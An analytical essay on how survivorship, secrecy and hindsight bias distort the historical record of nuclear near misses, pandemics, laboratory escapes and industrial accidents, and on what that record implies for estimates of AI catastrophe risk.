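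Some retellings exaggerate the famous near misses. NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* dates the Norwegian rocket launch to June 1995 instead of January and says Yeltsin defied protocol, which more careful accounts don't support. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes Arkhipov arguing with Savitsky at length before the submarine B-59 surfaced, but Arkhipov's own account contains no such argument. In 2012 the National Security Archive published documents that support a less dramatic version of the B-59 story. That same week, American television showed a re-enactment that a New York Times reviewer called "overheated".

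People involved can also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. Russia Matters reports that the military branches that ran Russia's warning system in 1995 were trying to keep control of it, and that the rocket alarm let them show how useful they were. The Kremlin was fighting a humiliating war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a reminder that Russia was still a nuclear power.

Correcting both errors would make the list longer and the average incident less dangerous. The first change raises the estimated annual risk and the second lowers it, so they may largely cancel if the extra incidents were minor, as the earlier calculations showed. But a single hidden case as serious as B-59 would matter more than a hundred false alarms that officers dismissed within a minute.

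### When a near miss feels like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk at Georgetown University, tested how people learn from narrow escapes. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a manager who, short of time, had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went smoothly. A second read that the flaw caused a problem but the sun's position happened to keep the spacecraft working. A third read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure.

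This is outcome bias, the habit of judging how safe a decision was by how it turned out. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that could wreck it. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger, but those who also knew the rover had come through earlier storms safely were more willing to drive.

It is reasonable to lower an uncertain estimate of risk after a safe outcome, but a near miss is more informative than an uneventful success because it shows that the hazard is real. Suppose a spacecraft is equally likely to have a sound design, which causes trouble on one launch in 100, or a flawed one, which causes trouble on one launch in five. Half of the troubled missions survive by luck. After a smooth launch, the chance that the design is flawed falls from 50% to 45%. After a lucky escape, it rises to 95%. An observer who recorded only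 that both missions succeeded would miss this difference.

The United States changed its launch rules after a false warning of a Soviet attack, but within months a different kind of error caused another. On 9 November 1979 someone fed a training scenario of a Soviet attack into the American missile-warning system. Two senators investigated, and in 1980 the command responsible changed its rules on the evidence needed before a launch. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the second false warning. According to Lewis and colleagues, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report first 220 and then 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from telling President Carter when a third call reported that no other warning system had detected them.

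### Has the risk of accidents fallen?

Some of the ways accidents used to happen no longer exist. Round-the-clock bomber flights, the type of mission that led to the Goldsboro accident, ended in 1968, and in 1987 the United States retired the type of missile involved in the Damascus accident. At its peak, the Soviet arsenal had tens of thousands of warheads, thousands of them ready for use at short notice (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and having fewer weapons in fewer places reduces the chances of an accident.

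Communication has also improved. In 1984 British officials proposed that NATO routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises involving nuclear weapons, and Chatham House reports that NATO now declares all its exercises. Since 1987 Washington and Moscow have run centres that notify each other of missile launches. But Norway and Russia have no such arrangement, so the failure of 1995 could happen again. Neither side used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the September 1983 alarm or Able Archer, though it was available both times.

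Near misses also seem to have become less frequent. *Too Close for Comfort*, published in 2014, lists 13 cases, the last of which ended in 2002. If cases had kept arising at the average rate of 1962 to 2002, the chance of none from 2003 to 2013 would have been about 3%. But the cases come in clusters, and counting the four from 1962 as one episode and the two from 1983 as another raises the chance to 9%.

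Secrecy weakens this evidence much further. The order to Soviet air units during Able Archer took 38 years to become public. If a similar order went out in 2010, historians might not learn of it until the 2040s, and until then the list would show the same lack of recent incidents as if it had never happened. The Norwegian rocket incident became famous almost at once because Yeltsin announced it, so quick disclosure depends on a government wanting publicity.

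Known lapses have continued since 2002. In August 2007 an American bomber flew across the country carrying six nuclear cruise missiles, apparently without its crew's knowledge. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear state, and took two days to acknowledge it. None of these incidents came close to causing a war, but each would have been dangerous in a crisis.

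Several changes may have raised the risk of a mistaken launch. China is expanding its forces, so the United States and Russia no longer have the only large arsenals. China also appears to be moving towards launching on warning, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars in 2024, and a damaged radar gives commanders less evidence for rejecting a false signal. Some governments are also considering using artificial intelligence to assess warnings. Petrov distrusted his computer partly because he knew how often it failed, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) observes that nobody really knows what part artificial intelligence will play, and that people can't be sure an assessment is right if they don't know how the system reached it.

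The risk that a nuclear weapon explodes by accident has very probably fallen since the 1960s. Investigators can also point to improvements that reduce the risk of war through a false alarm or a misread exercise, but nobody has measured the new dangers. The years since the Cold War may have been much safer, or they may only look safer because governments have not yet released the records of near misses.

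## What do pandemics and industrial accidents add?

Pandemics and industrial accidents have killed tens of millions of people, but they have always left many survivors to record them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed between 20 and 100 million people, or roughly 1 to 5% of a world population of under 2 billion. As with the Second World War, a loss of that size produces almost no selection effect.

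The record can still mislead for more ordinary reasons, such as uncounted deaths. From 2020 to 2023 governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* puts excess deaths over those years at 22.1 million. Excess deaths are those above the number that earlier trends predicted, so they include deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths that occurred because hospitals were overwhelmed. Even in the most closely watched pandemic in history, the official count missed about two deaths for every one it recorded.

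### How often do extreme pandemics occur?

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with known death tolls, they calculated intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They wanted to know how severe a disease becomes when medicine does little to stop it, so they left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and with them everything after 1945.

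The intensities had a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Among severe epidemics, an epidemic ten times as intense as another was only about five times as rare. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues let the rate change over time. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza could be expected once every 91 years around 1918, and once every 400 years at the rate of new outbreaks between 2000 and 2019.

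The estimated interval between epidemics as intense as COVID-19 depends on the death toll used. The deaths reported by mid-2021 give an interval of about 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths, and some models suggest that certain countries would otherwise have had up to eight times as many. Applying that factor to the whole world gives an interval of 209 years, which still means a 38% chance of such an epidemic within a century. On the same curve, WHO's estimate of excess deaths gives an interval of very roughly a century for COVID-19 as it actually happened.

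The 400-year figure is less certain than its 95% range of 332 to 489 years suggests. The range allows for errors of up to 50% in the historical records, but it depends on the epidemics of 1600 to 1945 being a fair guide to how severe a new disease would be today. Modern medicine should make new diseases less deadly, but air travel spreads them faster. Starting in 1600 also leaves out the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century.

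In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that would kill most of the world's population. They estimated that such a pandemic should now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment took only a year to arrive. No epidemic in their data comes close to that size, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the worst epidemic on record.

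The 1918 pandemic is little evidence of good management. Doctors had no influenza vaccine and did not know that a virus caused the disease. Most people survived because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected. COVID-19 is better evidence, since governments slowed its spread and companies produced vaccines within a year. But estimates of that benefit depend on models of what would have happened otherwise, and the factor of eight was the high end for some countries.

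### Laboratory escapes

An influenza strain called H1N1 stopped circulating among people in 1957 and came back in 1977. Chinese scientists isolated it that spring, and the Soviet Union reported it to WHO in December. It mostly infected people under 20, who had never been exposed to it. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* explains why the virus probably came from a laboratory. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, but the genes of the 1977 strain were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, so it had almost certainly been kept in a freezer in the years between.

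How the virus got out is less clear. Either a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine would explain the evidence. In April 1976, experts at a WHO meeting had urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because several investigators were reportedly planning to test them. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* attributes the 1977 outbreak to probable human negligence. Genetic differences suggest the virus had been spreading for about a year before anyone noticed, which makes the country of origin hard to establish.

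The cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, is much more certain. In the spring of 1979 workers at a military plant that produced anthrax removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and a nearby settlement. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the true number is unknown, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

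Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended when the spores had settled and the patients had died or recovered. The same missing filter at a plant that handled smallpox could have started an epidemic. The Soviet authorities did not contain the accident well, and the biology of the bacterium was the main reason more people did not die.

A near miss in 2005 involved H2N2, an influenza strain that spreads between people. It had not circulated since 1968, so almost nobody born after that year had any immunity to it. Test kits containing the virus went to laboratories in 18 countries. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

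The known escapes are probably an unrepresentative sample, because an escape is harder to notice when the disease is common. Scientists recognised the 1977 flu strain because it had been missing for twenty years. If a laboratory had released a strain that resembled one already circulating, the cases would have looked like ordinary flu. The Sverdlovsk escape became known because inhaled anthrax is so rare in nature that it raises suspicion, and because witnesses eventually talked. The number of known escapes is therefore a minimum.

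### Natural pandemics as a test of engineered ones

Marani and colleagues' 400-year figure applies mainly to diseases that reach people from animals. Laboratories can now make viruses that have not arisen in nature. In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread from person to person. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how two research groups looked for the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them. In the process, they created viruses that spread more easily among mammals than the natural strain. An American biosecurity board asked them to delay publication, and in early 2012 influenza researchers began a pause in such work that was meant to last 60 days but lasted more than eight months.

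A natural virus survives by spreading, and killing its host usually doesn't help it spread. Viruses that are both very lethal and easily spread may therefore be rare in nature, but a laboratory could select for both traits on purpose. Three centuries of natural epidemics show how often nature produces such viruses, but not how often people will. Someone who released a virus deliberately could also choose when and where to do it, including in several places at once.

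The record that does apply began only about fifteen years ago, when the H5N1 experiments became public. Even if no engineered virus has started a pandemic since then, this excludes only an annual risk above about 18%, by the 5% standard used for nuclear war. Investigators still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. If a laboratory accident did start that pandemic, it was the largest such accident on record and should not be counted as a natural pandemic.

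### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas over the city. Official counts put the deaths at a few thousand, and estimates that include later illness reach 15,000 or more. The refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cool and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas were both out of use.

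A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, but most of the expected deaths are from later cancers, which doctors cannot tell apart from ordinary ones. CleanTechnica's *Is Nuclear Power As Safe As The BBC Claims?* (2020) quotes Wikipedia's summary of the projections, which range from up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia to 16,000 across Europe and as many as 60,000 worldwide. Much of the difference depends on whether the projections count very small doses received by very many people.

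In March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident cost about $166 billion, the evacuation led to at least 573 deaths, and hundreds of cancer deaths were expected later. More than 100,000 people had to relocate long-term. The Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident* describes a British study completed in 2017 that concluded this relocation was far too large. If that is right, the authorities' response caused a good part of the harm.

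### What 216 nuclear accidents show

The nuclear industry usually estimates its risks by listing ways a reactor could fail and assigning a probability to each. Other researchers have estimated them from past accidents. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) compiled 216 accidents and incidents between 1952 and 2014 at reactors, fuel plants, mines and waste sites. They measured the cost of each event in dollars, including property damage, cleanup, lost production and fines, and added $6 million for each death, a low estimate of the value that American agencies put on preventing one.

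The analysis concentrates on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, since smaller ones are more likely to go unreported. The rate of these events fell substantially after the 1960s and seems to have levelled off since the late 1980s, at about three a year for every 1,000 reactors. With 388 reactors in operation, that comes to a little more than one a year.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 preprint on nuclear power accidents, reports that the median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive events became more extreme. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total cost of all 216 events. The preprint estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the published paper estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years to reach the same chance. The estimate changed so much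 because it depends on a handful of very large accidents.

The preprint also argued that the worst accidents form a class of their own, the "dragon kings" of its title. The four largest radiation releases cluster well above the rest, as if an accident that passes a certain size tends to run out of control. The statistical test for this used only 15 accidents and only just met the usual 5% significance threshold, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

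Two other studies found the industry's calculations too optimistic. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded that the accident record is enough to rule out those calculations. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, found that severe accidents are likely to be more common than expected, and thought this supported the theory that major accidents are unavoidable in complex systems like reactors. They had to rely on a newspaper's list of accidents and on Sovacool's data because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list.

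Critics of Sovacool's data are therefore also criticising part of Rose and Sweeting's evidence. NEI (2011), the American nuclear industry's trade association, objected that his definition of an accident was far too broad. In the preprint, one death or $50,000 of property damage is enough to count as an accident. The 2016 paper's $20 million threshold meets much of this objection. NEI also pointed out that American nuclear workers had only 0.09 industrial accidents per 200,000 hours worked in 2010, a lower rate than in manufacturing or even real estate. That is an achievement, but as with Heinrich's triangle, a low injury rate among workers doesn't imply a low chance of a meltdown.

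Specialists who do the industry's calculations reply that their figures often cover only failures that begin inside a plant during normal operation. If so, the figures can't fairly be compared with a record that includes tsunamis, though anyone who took them for the total risk was misled. Others say that each reactor is different and the industry learns from every accident, so the past accident rate describes plants that have since changed. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem and still find stable patterns. They also concede that they did not account for improvements made since Fukushima or the harm from burning coal instead, and that their forecasts have "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

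Another weakness of measuring accidents in dollars is that the total depends partly on how officials respond. If Japan evacuated too many people after Fukushima, that decision added to the accident's cost, and an identical accident with a smaller evacuation would look smaller.

*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study co-authored by Sornette, used a database of accident precursors, the near misses that American regulators analyse one at a time. It attributed 95% of the risk to external factors and calculated that designs that address them could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years.

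### The accident that has not happened yet

When rare accidents cause most of the damage (a heavy tail), the record can mislead even if nobody dies and nobody hides anything. Suppose an industry has one serious accident every year. Each has a 99% chance of costing $10 million and a 1% chance of costing $10 billion, so the true average is about $110 million. Complete and accurate records covering 50 years could still include no $10 billion accident, and an analyst relying on them would then estimate an average of $10 million.

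| Very large accidents in 50 years | Chance | Average cost on record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | $10 million |
| One | 31% | $210 million |
| Two or more | 9% | At least $410 million |

In six histories out of ten, the recorded average is an eleventh of the true one. In the other four, it is too high. These errors cancel across all possible histories, but the analyst has only one. By the 5% standard, 50 years without a very large accident are compatible with a chance of up to 5.8% a year, which would make the true average about $590 million.

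Leaving Chernobyl and Fukushima out of the 216 nuclear events reduces the average cost by about 84%. In the preprint's fitted curve, an accident that costs ten times as much is about 3.5 times as rare, so larger accidents contribute more to the average than smaller ones. Unless there is a limit on how large an accident can be, the average is infinite. The record doesn't show where that limit is, but the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the largest possible accident and $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher.

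A single disaster can also account for most of the deaths. In an earlier survey by Sovacool of 279 energy accidents, hydroelectric plants had under 1% of the accidents but 94% of the deaths, mostly because of the 1975 failure of the Shimantan dam in China, which he said killed 171,000 people. A pro-nuclear blogger objected in *Sovacool strikes again* (2008) that 62 dams had failed in that disaster and that 279 was an astonishingly small number of accidents. Both objections are about how complete the list is, and one disaster still dominates it. A similar list from early 1975, before the failure, would have made dams look far safer.

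### Evidence that management worked

The fall in the rate of nuclear accidents is good evidence that management reduced a risk, because the record includes every operating reactor and the reforms can be identified. According to the preprint, a loss of control at an experimental reactor in Idaho led designers to require that a rise in power should tend to slow the reaction. A 1957 fire at Windscale, in Britain, led to the general use of several barriers against leaks. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, plants built full-scale simulators to train their operators.

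Some of the improvement may not be real. Plants probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if nothing else had changed. Reforms also tend to follow unusually bad years, which are usually followed by ordinary ones even without reform. And lessons learned in one country aren't always applied in another. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl broke the rule learned in Idaho, because at low power its reaction tended to speed up as power rose. The plant had also had an accident in 1982, which *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) includes in its list of the costliest events, at $1.1 billion.

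Commercial aviation gives clearer evidence than nuclear power. A passenger's chance of dying on a flight has fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a change of that size soon shows up in the figures. Investigators also examine nearly every fatal crash. A few hundred reactors produce far less evidence, especially about accidents that happen decades apart.

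The strongest example of people managing a danger to the whole world is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricted the chemicals and later phased out nearly all of them. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

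Unlike most claims of good management, this one comes with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In a NASA-led team's simulation of a world that kept increasing its use of CFCs, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Enforcement also worked when someone broke the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

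Luck also helped protect the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If companies had used bromine instead of chlorine in their products, he argued, the world could have had severe ozone loss everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Were the successes chosen in hindsight?

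People who argue that humanity manages dangers well tend to cite ozone, aviation and clean air, and they choose these examples because they know how they turned out. Suppose there have been 30 serious hazards, each with a 30% chance of receding if people manage hazards badly and a 60% chance if they manage them well. The chance that at least five receded, enough for a list of five successes, is 97% under bad management and almost 100% under good management. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so such a list provides almost no evidence that people manage hazards well.

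If the same person had picked five hazards at random in advance and all five had receded, the ratio would be 0.6⁵ divided by 0.3⁵, which is 32. Even if these were the same five hazards, the strength of the evidence would depend on how the person chose them, as with Thomas's 100-year-olds.

A list of cases drawn up before the outcomes were known would probably have included some failures. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, doctors warned about it almost at once, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than either, because only a few dozen companies made CFCs, they found substitutes quickly, and the damage grew slowly enough for scientists to measure it before it became severe.

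The evidence that the ozone treaty worked comes from chemistry and measurement, so it holds even if the example was chosen in hindsight. Choosing it that way weakens only the inference from this case to how often people succeed. Critics of human competence also choose examples in hindsight, as Hellman did with Concorde.

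## How much should this weaken optimism about AI?

The two main arguments from history for optimism about AI are that earlier alarms about technology were mostly false and that societies adopted earlier technologies slowly enough to learn how to handle them. The problems with the historical record affect these arguments differently, and some reasons for optimism don't depend on the record at all.

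### What optimists infer from the past

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued from false alarms, writing that every important new technology, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", has set off a moral panic in which people come to believe that it will destroy society. Ben Landau-Taylor's list of failed apocalypses in Palladium makes a similar point. Andreessen accepts that many technologies have had bad effects, so he doesn't claim that a panic proves a technology harmless. He complains that panic inflates reasonable concerns until serious problems become harder to deal with.

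He has a separate reason for dismissing the fear that AI will kill everyone. He says that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Because this claim is about AI itself, biases in the historical record don't weaken it and false alarms about radio don't support it. His one argument from survival is a passing remark that nuclear weapons helped to prevent a third world war.

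The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs published a copy of Andreessen's essay with his own notes. The essay cites Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics. Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people appear in the archive. The doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s would be examples of such people.

The missing cases matter because alarms can be useful even when most of them are false. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that people raise the alarm about 8 of those 10 and about 40 of the 90 harmless ones. Five in six of these alarms are false, but the technologies that caused alarm are still about four times as likely to be harmful as the rest (17% compared with 4%). Someone who collected only the 40 false alarms could not discover this.

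People who worry about AI sometimes argue from single cases too. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) retells a favourite one. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is very weak evidence that experts who doubt the danger of AI are wrong.

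*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest version of the argument from slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will adopt AI at least as slowly wherever mistakes are serious, partly because tests can mislead. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests, where it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

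Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies have often cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors, and that regulators know how to prevent this. Their examples include garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation. They think caution has helped makers of self-driving cars. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which they regard as the most careful, leads the field.

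Accidents in these industries left plenty of survivors and investigators, so observer selection hardly affects the examples. Choosing the examples in hindsight could matter more, but Narayanan and Kapoor also include social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace harm to a particular product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

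*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does not conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because earlier technologies turned out well. It says there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, meaning no set of similar past events that would give a frequency, and it declines to estimate probabilities. It leaves out military AI and compares AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power plants rather than to nuclear war. Its forecast describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gave a blunter verdict on how prepared people are for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

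In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to an argument from survival. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* is their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify unusual restrictions on companies. They point out that automated tools for finding security flaws are freely available and have outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did. They ask why AI models would need extraordinary controls if societies absorbed that change without any.

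They concede that earlier changes were "not smooth or painless", since teenagers could once bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They also say this argument doesn't depend on slow adoption, because an attacker can use a new tool at once. It depends on defenders again gaining at least as much as attackers, and one earlier success is modest evidence that they will.

### Drawing from an urn

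Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which he counts as a grey ball because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from everyday materials. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could not have confiscated all the materials, and a few people would have destroyed cities out of malice, greed or curiosity. In Bostrom's view,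 physics rather than good management kept these weapons out of most people's hands.

His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He means that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing individual crimes and at solving global problems together. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

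The record is weak evidence against this hypothesis. If the urn holds 1,000 balls, exactly one of them black, and people have drawn 300, there is a 70% chance that they would have missed the black one so far. Someone who initially thought the hypothesis 50% likely should therefore lower its probability only to 41%.

The record tells us more about how common black balls are, which is what matters for the next draw. The simplest estimate works like Laplace's rule. The figures that follow are invented and are not Bostrom's. Start with a prior of one catastrophe in ten draws, which has the same effect as ten imaginary draws, one of them black. Then add *N* real draws that did not end in catastrophe. If the real draws are an imperfect guide to the next one, count each of them as only a fraction *w* of a full draw:

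estimated risk of the next draw = 1/(10 + *wN*)

If the weight *w* is 1, the calculation is ordinary Bayesian updating, and if *w* is 0, the record has no effect on the estimate. With ten past survivals, the estimate is 10% if *w* is 0, 7.7% if *w* is 0.3, and 5% if *w* is 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two, equivalent to 2 imaginary draws | 50% | 20% | 8.3% |
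| One in ten, equivalent to 10 imaginary draws | 10% | 7.7% | 5% |
| One in ten, equivalent to 100 imaginary draws | 10% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| One in 100, equivalent to 100 imaginary draws | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |

People who count every survival in full can still reach estimates that differ ninefold, from 0.9% to 8.3%, because they start with different priors. The third row shows that how firmly someone holds a prior also matters. Ten past survivals should barely change the estimate of someone with strong independent reasons for the one-in-ten figure, such as technical arguments about AI.

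We also have to choose which technologies count as draws. If we count only those that informed people thought could end civilization, there may have been about three. With *w* at 1, that gives 7.7%, the same as ten draws at a weight of 0.3. Counting every notable invention might give 1,000 draws and an estimate of 0.1%, but the prior would then make no sense, since nobody ever expected one in ten notable inventions to end civilization.

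The estimate also depends on whose record we use. Bostrom notes that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He leaves these cases out of humanity's record because other societies made the inventions. Adding one such catastrophe as an eleventh draw would raise the estimate from 5% to 9.5%, which removes nearly all the reassurance that the ten survivals provide.

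These estimates are for a single draw, and people will presumably keep inventing things. Someone who starts with an estimate of one in ten and counts past survivals in full should put the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten draws at 34%, even though each safe draw would lower the estimate for the next. Someone who gives past survivals no weight should put it at 53%.

### Would a riskier world have the same past?

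One reason to choose a weight below 1 is observer selection. In the discussion on Cold Button Issues, a commenter doubted that the anthropic shadow matters much for asteroids or volcanoes, because scientists know of few events, if any, that nearly caused human extinction. But the commenter thought a similar argument could still work, because people like us who lived with a much higher background risk would look back on a past much like ours. On this argument, the fact that earlier apocalypses didn't happen is weak evidence about new kinds. The commenter later worried that this was "too clever".

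Survival is still some evidence of safety, even though every survivor has a harmless record, because safer worlds leave more survivors, as in the volcano example. Suppose half of all civilizations draw from an urn with 10% black balls and half from one with 50%. After ten draws, every survivor will have drawn only harmless balls, but about 357 times as many survivors will have drawn from the safer urn as from the riskier one.

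Another commenter made the point with a coin that may turn a blue tile red each time it lands heads. People whose tile stays blue should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. Thomas later used a similar example with a coin and a dog.

The blogger replied with the example of an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than average. A survivor who knew about the assassin would also know that their own count was too low. This is correct, but the assassin has to know the coin's true bias to decide whom to kill, so a survivor who knows about him can infer that the true rate of heads is at least as high as the one they saw. Whether a natural disaster or a weapon kills someone doesn't depend in this way on how often such things kill.

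The blogger's remaining point was that a person can see a red tile but not their own death. The commenter agreed that the two cases differ in this way but didn't see why it should change the estimate.

Even if the commenter and Thomas are wrong, the correction is limited. The full anthropic shadow sets *w* to 0, which raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, but it requires very many inhabited worlds with the same unknown risk and a very narrow reference class. Someone who thinks this view has a 10% chance of being right would raise the estimate only to 5.5%. That half-point increase is much smaller than the difference between a prior of one in 100 and one in ten, and smaller than the effect of choosing a weight of 0.3 because AI is unlike earlier technologies.

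### Luck in the past cases

The correction for luck is different. The formula gives 5% rather than zero because it already allows for a lucky run of harmless draws. Bostrom means this kind of luck, since he thinks humanity could easily have drawn something worse. But the formula doesn't include any evidence we may have that people handled a particular technology in a way that nearly ended in catastrophe.

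Suppose one of the ten technologies had a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe. We can roughly account for this by counting it as a third of a catastrophe instead of a survival. The estimate becomes 1⅓ divided by 20, or 6.7%, the same as if we had halved the weight of all ten survivals. If three of the ten had been that dangerous, the estimate would return to 10%, and the record would give no reassurance. Luck can therefore matter more than observer selection, but only if there is good evidence that particular technologies came close to disaster. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, though historians disagree about how close they came to disaster, and many possible nuclear wars would not have ended civilization.

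### Doubt that AI resembles the earlier cases

The remaining reason for a low weight is that AI may differ from earlier technologies in the ways that made them manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes several of the claims behind this assumption, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without first aligning its goals with theirs. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already contradicted some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will, but grants that they are probably closer to right about how much jobs will change by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that AI,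 unlike nuclear weapons, has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Any value of *w* is a judgement about how much such differences matter, and people who agree on the history can reasonably disagree about it.

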